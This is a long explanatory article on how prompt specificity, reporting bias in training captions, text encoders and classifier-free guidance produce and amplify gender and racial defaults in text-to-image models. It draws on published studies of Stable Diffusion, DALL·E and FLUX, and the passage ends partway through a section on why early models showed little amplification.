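# How the specificity of a prompt affects bias in text-to-image generation

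## What a prompt leaves open and how a model fills it

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. The picture always contains far more detail than the prompt. For example, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document for the company's image generator, includes the test prompt "a portrait of a veterinarian". This prompt specifies an occupation and a type of picture, but not the veterinarian's gender, age, skin tone, clothing, workplace or country. A realistic portrait has to show something about nearly all of these. A prompt is underspecified when it leaves open an attribute that the image must show, and the default is what the model usually draws for that attribute. A prompt can be underspecified for one attribute and not another, as "a female veterinarian" is for age but not gender.

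In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) applied the linguistic concept of underspecification to image generation. They noted that texts and pictures leave out different things. A writer can mention a boss in English without specifying the boss's gender, but a picture of the boss's face can seldom leave it out. Many of their examples don't involve demographics. A picture of "a man counting money in a car" needs banknotes of some currency and a steering wheel on one side or the other, and a picture of a monkey cutting a cake needs something to cut it with. They argued that when the text leaves a detail open, a model is likely to fall back on correlations in its training data, so "a boss addressing workers" might produce a masculine boss. The position paper illustrated this risk with sample images but did not measure it.

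Hutchinson and colleagues also proposed two ways of handling what a prompt leaves open. Under "ambiguity in, ambiguity out", the picture stays as vague as the text, for instance by showing a stick figure or a person facing away. Under "ambiguity in, diversity out", the system returns a set of pictures that covers the range of readings. In *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) checked how often three systems of late 2022 (DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion) produced vague pictures when asked for portraits of, say, "a powerful person". For each system, even one of the three annotators found no visual cue to gender, skin colour or age in at most 11% of images, so the pictures nearly always supplied details that the prompt had left open. The prompts asked for photographic portraits, which makes vague pictures less likely, but many users ask for such portraits too.

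### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the systems in this literature are diffusion models. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes two linked phases: a fixed process that gradually corrupts images into noise, and a learned process that reconstructs structure from noise. During training, a neural network sees noisy versions of captioned images and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program needs only the learned half:

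1. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
2. The program fills a grid with random numbers. A starting number, the seed, determines which ones.
3. The network estimates how much of the grid is noise, given the vectors, and removes a little of it. This step repeats many times.
4. A decoder converts the cleaned grid into pixels.

This process is called latent diffusion, and *What the DAAM* (2022) describes it in similar terms. "Latent" refers to the grid, a compressed version of the image that takes less computation to process than the pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the design that Stable Diffusion is based on, including the cross-attention layers through which the text vectors influence each round of noise removal. Many newer models use flow matching, which replaces the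 random denoising process with a deterministic path from noise to image. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) treats the sources of bias in the two designs as structurally the same.

The person's gender and age take shape as the noise gives way to a face, without any of the four steps explicitly deciding them. They depend on the text vectors and on the random numbers the process started from. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, write this as x = g(e, ε), where the image x is a function of the text embedding e and the noise ε. A seed determines the noise, so a new seed gives a different picture even when everything else is fixed, and reusing the seed reproduces the original. One picture of a male veterinarian is therefore no evidence of a default. Even three are weak evidence, since a model that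 drew men and women equally often would produce three men in a row one time in eight. Park and colleagues generate ten images per prompt, with fixed seeds so that others can reproduce them.

A prompt's effect on the image also depends on how the system processes it. Samplers commonly use classifier-free guidance, which pushes the output harder towards the prompt. Some newer models encode the prompt with a language model that is also given a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for reading or expanding the user's words. Some products add prompt rewriting, where a language model expands or alters the request before the image generator receives it. The text that shapes the image may therefore differ from what the user typed.

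Not every current system is a diffusion model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes 4o image generation as autoregressive, unlike the DALL·E series. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, conditioning each piece on those before it. A system can also combine the two approaches. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), an outside study, inferred from 4o's images that the system uses a diffusion component to decode them.

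### The default as a probability

For either kind of system, one identity from elementary probability separates what the prompt fixes from what the model supplies. Let c be the prompt, x the image, and a an attribute that c does not mention, such as gender. Then

p(x | c) = Σₐ p(x | a, c) · p(a | c)

In words, the chance of getting a particular image from the prompt is a sum over the possible values of a. Each term multiplies the chance that an image generated from the prompt shows that value by the chance of getting this particular image among the images that show it. *FairT2I* (2025), which proposes a way to rebalance such attributes, describes image generation as a mixture of this kind. The default is the factor p(a | c). If 80 of every 100 portraits of a veterinarian show a man, then p(man | "a portrait of a veterinarian") is 0.8, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to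 a choice of gender. This only requires that a be readable from the image, or that "cannot tell" count as one of its values. For sexual orientation or many disabilities, "cannot tell" would usually be the answer.

A default can be lopsided without being a stereotype. Normalised entropy is one measure of how lopsided it is. With k possible values and shares p₁ to pₖ, it equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ divided by log k, which gives 0 when every image shows the same value and 1 when all values are equally common. A nine-to-one split between two values scores about 0.47. The score doesn't show which of the two values is more common, because it would be the same if they were swapped.

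Calling a default biased requires a reference distribution, the mix of attributes that counts as unbiased. Smith and colleagues find that researchers mainly compare the images with either a uniform mix, such as half men and half women, or real-world figures, such as labour statistics. If four in five workers in an occupation are women, a model that draws women half the time is balanced by the uniform standard but underrepresents women by the real-world one. OpenAI publishes entropy scores in its addendum but declines to name a correct mix.

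If the user states the attribute, as in "a portrait of a female veterinarian", and the image shows what the words ask for, p(a | c) no longer matters, because the user has made the choice. But this is a new prompt, and its images need not resemble the women that the old prompt sometimes produced. In an invented example, the original prompt gives 80 men and 20 women, and half the men but only two of the women have grey hair, so 42 images in 100 show grey hair. If the new prompt always gives women, and they look like the earlier 20, the share with grey hair drops to 10%. The veterinarians now look younger, although the prompt didn't mention age. If the share drops to zero, the word "female" has changed the images by more than the existing correlation between gender and grey hair explains. Both are cases of spillover, a change in unstated parts of an image caused by naming one attribute.

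Stating the attribute also leaves the model's default unchanged. The next user who types "a portrait of a veterinarian" still gets 80 men. A latent bias is a stereotyped default that shows only when the prompt leaves the attribute open, so someone who always specifies gender will never see this one. Smith and colleagues therefore call adding demographic words a superficial patch, which shifts the burden of fairness to the user.

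### Why a stereotyped default counts as a harm

A single picture of a male veterinarian is not a problem, but a pattern of such pictures can be, and so can the way a model pairs words with faces. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that neither a portrait of a Black woman nor the phrase "an angry person" is offensive alone, but a model that generates the portrait from the phrase may reproduce an old stereotype. They class this as representational harm, which falls most heavily on marginalised groups with a history of being stereotyped. Smith and colleagues add that people may take what they see in generated images as typical, and user studies have found that skewed images can alter people's estimates of how groups are really distributed.

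The scale of use makes both concerns more serious. People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). It is hard to learn from OpenAI how those tools currently handle demographic details that a prompt leaves out. Its 2025 addendum included tables on gender, race and skin tone, but the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests on sexual content, violence and other policy areas and has no evaluation of demographic defaults.

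### Default, adherence and spillover

Discussions of prompt detail and bias often merge three questions: what the model draws when the prompt leaves a detail open, whether the image matches a detail the prompt specifies, and what else in the image changes when it does. The second question is about adherence, or how reliably the image shows what the prompt asks for. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the research paper behind DALL·E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues call this "prompt following" and say that image models are generally weak at it, often overlooking words or their order.

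A model can follow explicit requests well yet produce little variety when a prompt leaves an attribute open. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested the two abilities separately on everyday objects, using prompts that omitted an attribute and prompts that specified it. One Stable Diffusion model drew refrigerators in few colours by default but in many when prompts named the colour. Across widely used models, going from 1.5 billion to 8.1 billion parameters improved performance on explicit requests but reduced default variety. The test did not include people, so it does not establish the same trade-off for gender or race.

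*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests prompts about people by writing each scene in three versions. The neutral prompt leaves an attribute unstated ("A person sprinting on a track field"), the stereotype prompt states the stereotypical attribute ("A Black person sprinting"), and the anti-stereotype prompt states a contrasting one ("A White person sprinting"). Images from the neutral prompt show the model's default. Images from the other two show how often the model follows the stated attribute, and whether it does so less often when the attribute goes against the stereotype. To label thousands of images, Dai and colleagues used two vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about what an image shows. Twelve people also rated the images for a sample of 100 scenes, and their ratings correlated with those of the two VLMs at 0.76 and 0.78.

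To measure spillover, Park and colleagues exclude any attribute that the prompt states from their bias score and measure only the rest. For "a male computer programmer", they score ethnicity, age and appearance but not gender. Their prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair, although it mentioned neither race nor hair. A test of gender alone would have counted these images as a success.

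### OpenAI's claim about grounding

OpenAI uses "grounding" to mean adding specific attributes to a prompt so that the model has fewer left to choose. In the DALL·E 3 system card, OpenAI states that a well-specified prompt enables the model to "adhere more closely to instructions", thereby "mitigating certain latent and ungrounded biases". OpenAI applied this idea by having ChatGPT automatically add such attributes to users' prompts.

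OpenAI's system card supports this with example pictures, not counts. One pair compares "a cat dancing to music" with "an orange cat dancing to calypso music", and the added words do produce a more definite scene. The example about bias gives weaker support. Its prompt describes a concert with a woman on violin and a man on guitar, and specifies only the man's ethnicity. The prompt set the guitarist's ethnicity in both versions, but when he was "Asian", the violinist tended to look Asian too, while "African" did not affect her in the same way.

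## How defaults are learned from captions that leave things out

An image model learns what a veterinarian looks like from pictures whose captions contain the word. When a prompt doesn't specify the veterinarian's gender, the closest matches in the training data are pictures whose captions don't specify it either. Those pictures are not a random sample of veterinarians, because people tend to mention what is unusual in a caption and skip what seems obvious. As a result, pictures whose captions omit such details look more alike than pictures of the subject as a whole.

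### What people leave out of captions

Researchers call this tendency reporting bias. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) defined it as "the discrepancy between what exists and what people mention", and *Towards reporting bias in visual-language datasets* (2023) credits the idea to a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) examined 500 photographs in which annotators had labelled almost everything visible. The average photograph contained about eight main objects, and the average caption mentioned 2.7 of them.

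*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) explains the omissions with the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, under which people try to be informative without saying more than the listener needs. In written English, "people murder" is more likely to appear than "people breathe", because nobody needs to be told that people breathe. "Green banana" is more likely than "yellow banana" for the same reason. Betker and colleagues note that captions in large image datasets similarly leave out the sink in a kitchen, the number of objects in a scene, and the objects' colours and sizes.

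Leaving a detail out of captions skews the training data only if it happens more often for some kinds of picture than for others. In an invented set of 100 banana pictures, 80 show yellow bananas and 20 show green ones. If half the captions for each colour mention it, the pictures whose captions don't are still 80% yellow. But if captions mention the colour in 15 of the green pictures and only four of the yellow ones, the remaining captions belong to 76 yellow pictures and five green ones, which makes the yellow share 94%. A model that learns the plain word "banana" from these captions will draw green bananas less often than they occur in its training images.

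### Stable Diffusion and its training captions

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether the same thing happens with gender and jobs. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose training images and captions come from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images from the web. For each of 62 occupations they generated 500 images from each of four prompts:

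- "A photo of the face of" the worker
- "A portrait photo of" the worker
- a photo of the worker "smiling"
- a photo of the worker "at work"

For comparison, Seshadri and colleagues randomly selected 500 training images whose captions contained the name of the occupation. They used CLIP, an image-recognition model, to label the people in both sets as male or female, and kept only images with a single face and a confident label. On a sample of 200 images, 98% of CLIP's labels matched the majority view of seven human raters, though the labels are based on appearance and include only two genders.

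Their measure of bias amplification for an occupation is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. Each term is a distance from an even split, so A is positive when the output is more lopsided than the training data. For version 1.4, A averaged 12.57 percentage points across occupations and prompts. On this measure, the model seemed to exaggerate the stereotypes in its data considerably.

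Another possible explanation is that the captions often gave the person's gender, whereas the four test prompts never did. On average, 59.5% of captions indicated gender through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a name. Caption writers did so for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Across occupations, the share of captions marking someone as female tended to fall as the share of women in the images rose (a correlation of −0.458).

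In the training sample, for example, women made up 17.6% of the mechanics. If captions give the gender of 68% of these women and 30% of the men, then women with ungendered captions are 5.6% of all the mechanics (0.176 × 0.32) and men with ungendered captions are 57.7% (0.824 × 0.70). Women would then be about 9% of the mechanics with ungendered captions, about half their share in the full sample, and about 33% of those with gendered captions.

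Seshadri and colleagues illustrate the effect on A with engineers. In their example, 10% of generated engineers are women, against 25% in the training images, so

A = |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points.

But the 25% is an average of two groups. Women are 40% of the engineers whose captions indicate gender and 10% of those whose captions don't. Only the captions that don't indicate gender resemble the prompt, and measured against the images with those captions, A = 40 − 40 = 0.

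The full results only partly match this illustration. Women are 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample, according to the paper's appendix. Version 1.5 generated 10.6% women with the face prompt, close to the figure in the example, but version 1.4 generated fewer than 3% with every prompt. If 10% is the right figure for ungendered captions, version 1.4 still amplified the bias by more than 7 percentage points.

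Across all occupations, switching to ungendered captions lowered the average for version 1.4 from 12.57 to 8.66 points. Seshadri and colleagues then tried a second adjustment, because captions and prompts differ in more than gender words. Captions containing "president" often describe the head of a company or a basketball organisation, while the model usually drew a national leader. They used a language model to find the 500 training images whose captions were most similar to the prompt, and compared the generated images with those. This reduced the average to 6.76 points, and combining both adjustments reduced it to 4.35.

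| Training captions compared | Face prompt (1.4) | Portrait prompt (1.4) | All prompts (1.4) | All prompts (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender | 6.49 | 13.58 | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions without gender | 1.11 | 8.72 | 4.35 | 3.59 |

With both adjustments, the remaining amplification was not significantly different from zero for the face and "smiling" prompts. It was significant for the portrait and "at work" prompts, so something else in those prompts must also affect the result.

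### Training captions as prompts

Seshadri and colleagues also removed the mismatch altogether by using the training captions themselves as prompts, with ten images for each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure makes the model look better than it should, because most of the captions gave the gender, and the images generated from those captions matched the gender in the training image 98.41% of the time. For captions without gender, average amplification was 2.05 points, which is small but significantly above zero.

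The 2.05 and the table's 8.66 both use training images with ungendered captions, but the 8.66 comes from short test prompts and the 2.05 from prompts that use the captions' own wording. Most of the gap between the model and its ungendered training data therefore depends on how the prompt is worded. However, a model given a caption from its own training data may partly recall the matching image, which would make the two sets agree more closely than they would for a new prompt.

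The default for an occupation also depends on the rest of the prompt, since a few neutral words can lead the model to draw on quite different training pictures. Women were 55% of the veterinarians in the training sample. Version 1.4 produced women in 45% of the portrait photos and 90% of the photos "at work", although neither phrase mentions gender. For mechanics, three of the prompts produced women less than 2% of the time, while "at work" produced them 35% of the time. Neither result is close to the 9% calculated above for ungendered captions.

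The averages also leave out some of the largest mismatches. Seshadri and colleagues excluded any occupation that leaned towards one gender in the training images and the other in the output, because A would not describe such a reversal properly. Five occupations reversed with every prompt in both versions. For supervisor, one of the five, 65% of the training images showed women, but version 1.4 drew women at most 18% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues do not explain these reversals. They may have the same cause as the other gaps, if most captions that omit a supervisor's gender accompany images of men, but nobody has shown this.

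### The same test on objects

If bare captions shape defaults in general, the pattern should appear for things as well as people. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, tested this with a method for scoring how varied a model's images are. For a cookie, it works as follows:

1. A language model writes six prompts that mention a cookie without describing it. Three are ordinary ("a cookie during Christmas festivities") and three are odd ("a cookie in a volcano crater"). The image model makes 100 images from each.
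2. The language model lists attributes that cookies can vary in, such as shape, and turns each into a question with a set of possible answers.
3. GPT-4o, a model that can read images, answers the question for every picture. Pictures that fit none of the answers drop out, usually because they contain no cookie.
4. The normalised entropy of the answers gives the score, so a higher score means more varied cookies.

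GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 90.2% of 1,000 images.

To compare models with their training data, Rassin and colleagues chose 50 combinations of an object and an attribute. They searched LAION for captions that mention the object and used GPT-4o to discard any that stated or implied the attribute. For example, "A classic chocolate chip cookie" was unsuitable for studying shape because it implies a round cookie. They then scored the training images paired with the remaining captions, up to 150 per object, and used each caption as a prompt to generate 20 new images.

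The generated images were about as varied as the real ones. Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 both scored 0.62, against 0.64 for their training images, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.68 against 0.65. The same attribute values were common in both sets, with correlations between their frequencies of 0.86 for version 1.1, 0.88 for 1.4 and 0.73 for 2.1. The total variation distance, which is the share of images that would have to change category for the two distributions to match exactly, was between 10% and 13%.

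These prompts, too, came from the training data. When Rassin and colleagues used newly written prompts instead, the correlations fell to between 0.61 and 0.72, and the distance rose to 17% or 18%. The models still resembled their training data, but less closely, as one would expect if part of the earlier match came from reusing captions from the training data.

The test shows that these models reproduce the mix of images whose captions omit the attribute. It does not show that reporting bias created the mix, because Rassin and colleagues did not compare it with the images whose captions state the attribute. In LAION, bananas whose captions omit color might be mostly yellow because people mention the color only when it is green, or because most photographed bananas are yellow. The evidence for reporting bias comes from Seshadri and colleagues, who found that captions for male and female mechanics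 differ in how often they indicate gender.

### How far the captions explain the defaults

A much larger study of gender supports the link between training data and defaults. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in an earlier LAION collection. For thousands of words such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated how often images with the word in their captions showed women. They then generated 100 images for each word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. Across words, the share of women in the training images accounted for 64% of the variation in the share of women generated by version 1.1, and 63% for version 1.4.

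This is compatible with the amplification that Seshadri and colleagues first measured. A straight-line fit shows that words paired with more women in the training data also get more women in the output, but the fit would be just as good if the model exaggerated every imbalance by the same factor. Girrbach and colleagues also counted all captions containing a word, whether or not they gave the gender, so their result can't separate the effect of captions that omit gender from that of the data overall. The straight line leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained, and allowing for curved relationships explains only one to three percentage points more. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that indirect associations contribute, where a word picks up a gender skew from other words that often appear beside it.

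Their results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with images of people who weren't white. About 28% of the people they detected looked white, roughly four times as many as in the next largest group, and for more than half, the image showed too little to tell their race or ethnicity. The case that bare captions produce racial defaults therefore rests mainly on analogy with gender and objects.

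The evidence indicates that when a prompt omitted gender, early versions of Stable Diffusion largely reproduced the gender balance of training images whose captions also omitted it. The models also exaggerated that balance somewhat, by an amount that depended on the prompt. The text encoder may have caused part of this exaggeration, but Seshadri and colleagues could not check because the encoder comes from CLIP, whose training data is not public.

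Explaining where the skew comes from doesn't make the defaults acceptable. If caption writers label the women among mechanics and leave the men unlabelled, the stereotype is already in the captions, and a model that copies the unlabelled pictures passes it on. Someone who types "mechanic" still gets fewer women than the model's training images contain. Whether a model should match its captions, its images, the workforce or an even split is a separate choice, and Seshadri and colleagues note that preserving a bias from the training data may be undesirable even if the model doesn't amplify it.

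If uneven captions cause part of the problem, better captions might reduce it. Seshadri and colleagues recommend rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people type. Developers have since rewritten captions on a huge scale, but mainly to make models follow prompts more closely.

### Long captions written by machines

For DALL·E 3, Betker and colleagues (2023) trained a captioning model on a small set of long, detailed descriptions and ran it on every image in their dataset. In one of their examples, the web caption for a picture of a bathtub reads only "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". The new caption describes the bath, the wooden wall behind it, three hanging lamps, a window and a potted plant. Machine-written captions made up 95% of those used to train DALL·E 3. Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* that Stable Diffusion adopted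 machine-written captions with its third release and that Playground v3, another image model, was trained only on them.

In principle this could change defaults in two ways. If a captioning model mentions gender equally often for men and women, the pictures with ungendered captions will have the same gender mix as the rest, so reporting bias no longer adds to the skew, though any imbalance in the pictures themselves remains. But if the captions nearly always mention gender, the image model sees few examples that resemble an ungendered prompt, so it has little from which to learn how to respond to one. Betker and colleagues recognised this problem for short prompts generally. They concluded that such a model works best when every prompt is long and descriptive, and they used a language model to expand short ones.

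To isolate the effect of captions, Brack and colleagues further trained copies of an early model, Stable Diffusion 1.1, on the same million images in the same order, changing only the captions. One copy used the original LAION captions, and others used machine-generated captions of various lengths, up to about 60 words. They then tested the models with more than 1,000 short prompts and three longer versions of each.

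Training on the best long captions improved prompt following for prompts of every length, but it made the images from short prompts blander and more alike. For "fog rolling into New York City", the model trained on long captions produced less varied pictures than the one trained on web captions. Across prompts, it tended to fill unspecified backgrounds with plain grey. Brack and colleagues attribute this to training on captions that describe everything, so the model defaults to the most generic choice when a short prompt leaves something out. They recommend giving each training image a caption of random length, which recovered much of the lost variety without weakening prompt following.

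*How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* tests how captions affect the gender of the people in generated images, using 100 images for each of 150 occupations. Its supplement compares the gender mix in the training images with the mix in each set of captions. Machine captions matched the images closely. LAION captions mentioned men much less often than the images showed them, as one would expect if people don't bother to specify that someone is a man.

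Training on accurate machine captions led the models to generate men and women in roughly the same proportions as the training images. Those images were unbalanced and had a larger share of men than the starting model's output, so the share of men went up.

Brack and colleagues found that a model trained on LAION captions drew more men than the starting model, but the increase was smaller than with accurate captions. This is harder to explain, because if people often leave out men's gender, ungendered captions should go disproportionately with men, and training on them should produce the larger increase. Brack and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to the captions mentioning men less often, which is a different mechanism from the one Seshadri and colleagues propose. Many web captions also have little to do with the picture, so training on them may simply have changed the model less.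 The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

There were exceptions even with accurate captions. Men made up fewer than 30% of the psychologists in the training images and captions but about 80% in the generated images, possibly because the dataset contained few psychologists. Brack and colleagues conclude that neither the captions nor the images are enough to predict a model's gender bias, and that components trained earlier, such as the text encoder, also influence it. Their experiment gave an existing model a relatively short period of further training, so a model trained on long captions from the start might behave differently.

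Comparisons of released models are consistent with the loss of variety but cannot identify its cause. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used thirteen open models from 2022 to 2025 to generate pictures of 200 categories of object and animal, then trained image classifiers on the pictures and tested them on real photographs. When the prompt was only the name of the category, newer models generally produced worse training material, and the analysis suggests that a narrower range of images was one reason. Rassin and colleagues' scores for twelve models also tend to be lower for newer ones. But newer models differ from older ones in size, design and the selection of attractive training images, as well as in their captions.

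In Adamkiewicz and colleagues' tests, prompts with two or three sentences of description produced a wider range of images. But each description came from a different real photograph, so much of the added variety was already in the prompts. A person who types the same short prompt many times would not get this benefit.

Developers now vary the captions deliberately. The dataset behind *Nucleus-Image* (2026) keeps several captions for each picture. When the original web text matches the picture moderately well, the captioning model receives both, so that it can preserve names and other specifics. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) released 103.8 million images with captions from four models, because captions from only one would bias an image model trained on them towards a single style of prompt. One of the four writes short captions that resemble ordinary user prompts, which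 gives the image model more practice with short prompts, much as Brack and colleagues recommend. To test the dataset, Aubin and colleagues trained an image model on it and reported its scores on GenEval and DPG, two benchmarks of prompt following that do not measure who appears when a prompt leaves gender or ethnicity unspecified.

Machine captions also leave things out. Kamath and colleagues searched several datasets for captions that give the number of objects in a picture. They estimate that 1.7% of LAION captions do so, against 6% in the training data of LLaVA-1.5, an image-reading model trained partly on machine-written text. Captions that place one event before or after another made up less than 1% of both. For the same photographs, the instructions given to the writers of two newer datasets produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position as the instructions for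 an older one did. Kamath and colleagues did not count mentions of gender or ethnicity. If a captioning model reliably mentions gender but seldom ethnicity, recaptioning could make gender defaults follow the images more closely while leaving ethnicity as unspecified as before.

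## How text encoding and guidance strengthen a default

A default starts with the captions, but a model at its usual settings can produce pictures that are much more uniform than its training data. The text encoder and classifier-free guidance can both contribute to this.

### Neutral phrases in the text encoder

A text encoder gives similar phrases similar vectors. If the vectors for "a person" are closer to those for "a man" than to those for "a woman", the rest of the model receives input that already leans towards men. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) looked for this bias in three versions of Stable Diffusion. They collected photo captions that contained "person" or "people" and no other word for a human, then made a feminine and a masculine copy of each by swapping in "woman" or "man". They used the same seed for all three prompts in a set.

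Wu and colleagues compared the prompts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In version 1.4, one set of neutral captions had an average similarity of 0.931 to the masculine copies and 0.909 to the feminine ones. The neutral captions were also closer to the masculine copies after denoising (0.798 against 0.770) and in the finished pictures, on every measure they tried. The same was true at each stage in versions 2.0 and 2.1.

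However, a smaller gap in the encoder doesn't reliably mean a smaller gap in the pictures. In version 2.0 the encoder similarities were almost equal, at 0.982 and 0.980, yet the gap between the pictures was about as large as in version 1.4. Either very small differences in the text vectors matter, or later parts of the model add their own bias. The measurements can't show which explanation is right. They also compare whole pictures rather than counting men and women, so some of the resemblance could come from backgrounds.

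### What guidance does to an unstated attribute

Under classifier-free guidance, the sampler runs the network twice at every denoising step, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅. It then exaggerates the difference between the two noise estimates. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the combined estimate as

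ε̃ = ε(xₜ, ∅) + w · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

where xₜ is the noisy image at step t and w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the empty-prompt terms cancel and the sampler uses the prompted estimate as it stands, which amounts to no guidance. Above 1, it goes further in the direction in which the prompt changed the estimate. Typical defaults are 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4 for FLUX.2, a newer open model. (Some papers count from zero, so that their w = 0 means no guidance.)

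In an idealised account, the guided sampler draws images from the distribution

p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)^w

Here p(x) is the chance of getting image x from an empty prompt, and p(c | x) measures how well the prompt fits the image. Raising the second factor to the power w favours the images that fit best. To see what happens to an attribute a that the prompt doesn't mention, suppose that the prompt fits all the images showing the same value of a equally well. Then p(c | x) can be replaced by p(c | a), and adding up the images for each value gives p_w(a | c) ∝ p(a) · p(c | a)^w. By Bayes' rule, p(c | a) is proportional to p(a | c) / p(a), so

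p_w(a | c) ∝ p(a | c)^w · p(a)^(1−w)

Suppose that an empty prompt produces a man half the time, p(a) = 0.5, and that "a portrait of a lawyer" produces a man 70% of the time without guidance. The odds of a man are then 7 to 3, or 2.33. Because the empty prompt is balanced, guidance raises these odds to the power w. At w = 4 they become about 30 to 1, or 97%. At w = 7 they are about 376 to 1, or 99.7%. A user would see about three women in every ten pictures without guidance, and perhaps one in 400 at w = 7.

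The result depends as much on the empty prompt as on the user's, as these invented cases show:

| Men, empty prompt | Men, prompt at w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 | w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 45% | 50% | 60% | 74% |

In the second row, the word "lawyer" doesn't change the share of men, so guidance has no difference to amplify. In the third row, the unguided prompt gives mostly women, but a smaller share than an empty prompt does. Guidance amplifies that difference until most of the pictures show men. Guidance therefore strengthens the prompt's shift away from the empty-prompt results, and that shift is not always toward the group that is the majority without guidance.

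Real samplers only approximate this. Images of the same group vary in how well they fit a prompt, and a group that includes a few near-perfect matches gains more than its average fit would suggest. Applying the formula to a noisy image at each step also doesn't produce exactly the distribution above. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the target distribution from the distribution of generated images, and measure the latter.

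### Counting people at different guidance scales

Kim and colleagues began with a toy model in which the true shares were known. They coloured handwritten digits red or green, using digits to represent occupations and colours to represent gender. The share of red ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. Without guidance, the trained model's output was within about 2 percentage points of these shares. The difference between the output and the true shares grew as they increased the guidance scale, and about two thirds of the change came between the two lowest settings. The formula also predicts an early rise, with half of the total increase in the first row of the table occurring by w = 2.

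Faces were then generated for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. On FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the scales. At the scale where each occupation's split was most uneven, the share was an average of 44.3 points from even, or about 94 pictures of one gender in every 100.

The direction of the changes fits the third row of the table. For the 25 occupations with US workforce figures, Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance using four wordings of each prompt. On FLUX.2, higher guidance increased the share of the real-world majority gender in 96.2% of cases where that majority was male, but in only 39.6% of cases where it was female. Prompts that produced less than 63% women at low guidance tended to produce even fewer at high guidance. Stable Diffusion 3 had a similar threshold of 61%.

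Kim and colleagues infer that both models lean female when the prompt is empty, so guidance pushes many occupations towards men. To test this, they replaced the empty prompt with one shifted towards "male". The dividing line moved to 50% on FLUX.2 and 52% on Stable Diffusion 3, which is good evidence that the empty prompt affects the direction. Why it leans female is unknown, because neither model's training data is public. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may have rebalanced the data. If so, an attempt to include more women would have strengthened male stereotypes at the settings people use.

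Guidance had a less predictable effect on race. In Stable Diffusion 3 images classified into four racial groups, stronger guidance increased the largest group's share for "author" but reduced it for "singer" and "scientist". For "photographer", it increased the shares of two groups.

Rahman and colleagues tested three prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used CLIP to score how masculine each picture looked. Across guidance scales, the average score was high for a lawyer and low for a librarian, but stayed near the midpoint for a scientist. This suggests that guidance doesn't create a gender skew when the prompt doesn't already produce one. But the scientist was wearing goggles, and an average near the midpoint could also come from faces that were hard to classify with CLIP.

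Like guidance, the number of denoising steps affects bias. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained small models on deliberately biased sets of digits and faces. The output was more biased than the training data with high guidance, and less biased with low guidance and few denoising steps. They also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and changed only the number of steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, rising with the number of steps even after image quality had stopped improving. They suspect that the errors from taking few, large steps divert some images from the most common path.

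### Why early models showed so little amplification

These results seem to conflict with the caption-matching study, where Stable Diffusion 1.4 exaggerated the gender imbalance in its training data by only 4.35 points on average once the captions resembled the prompts, and by 2.05 when the prompts were ungendered captions. At the default guidance scale of 7.5, the formula predicts that an occupation with 30% women would end up with almost none, a change of nearly 30 points.

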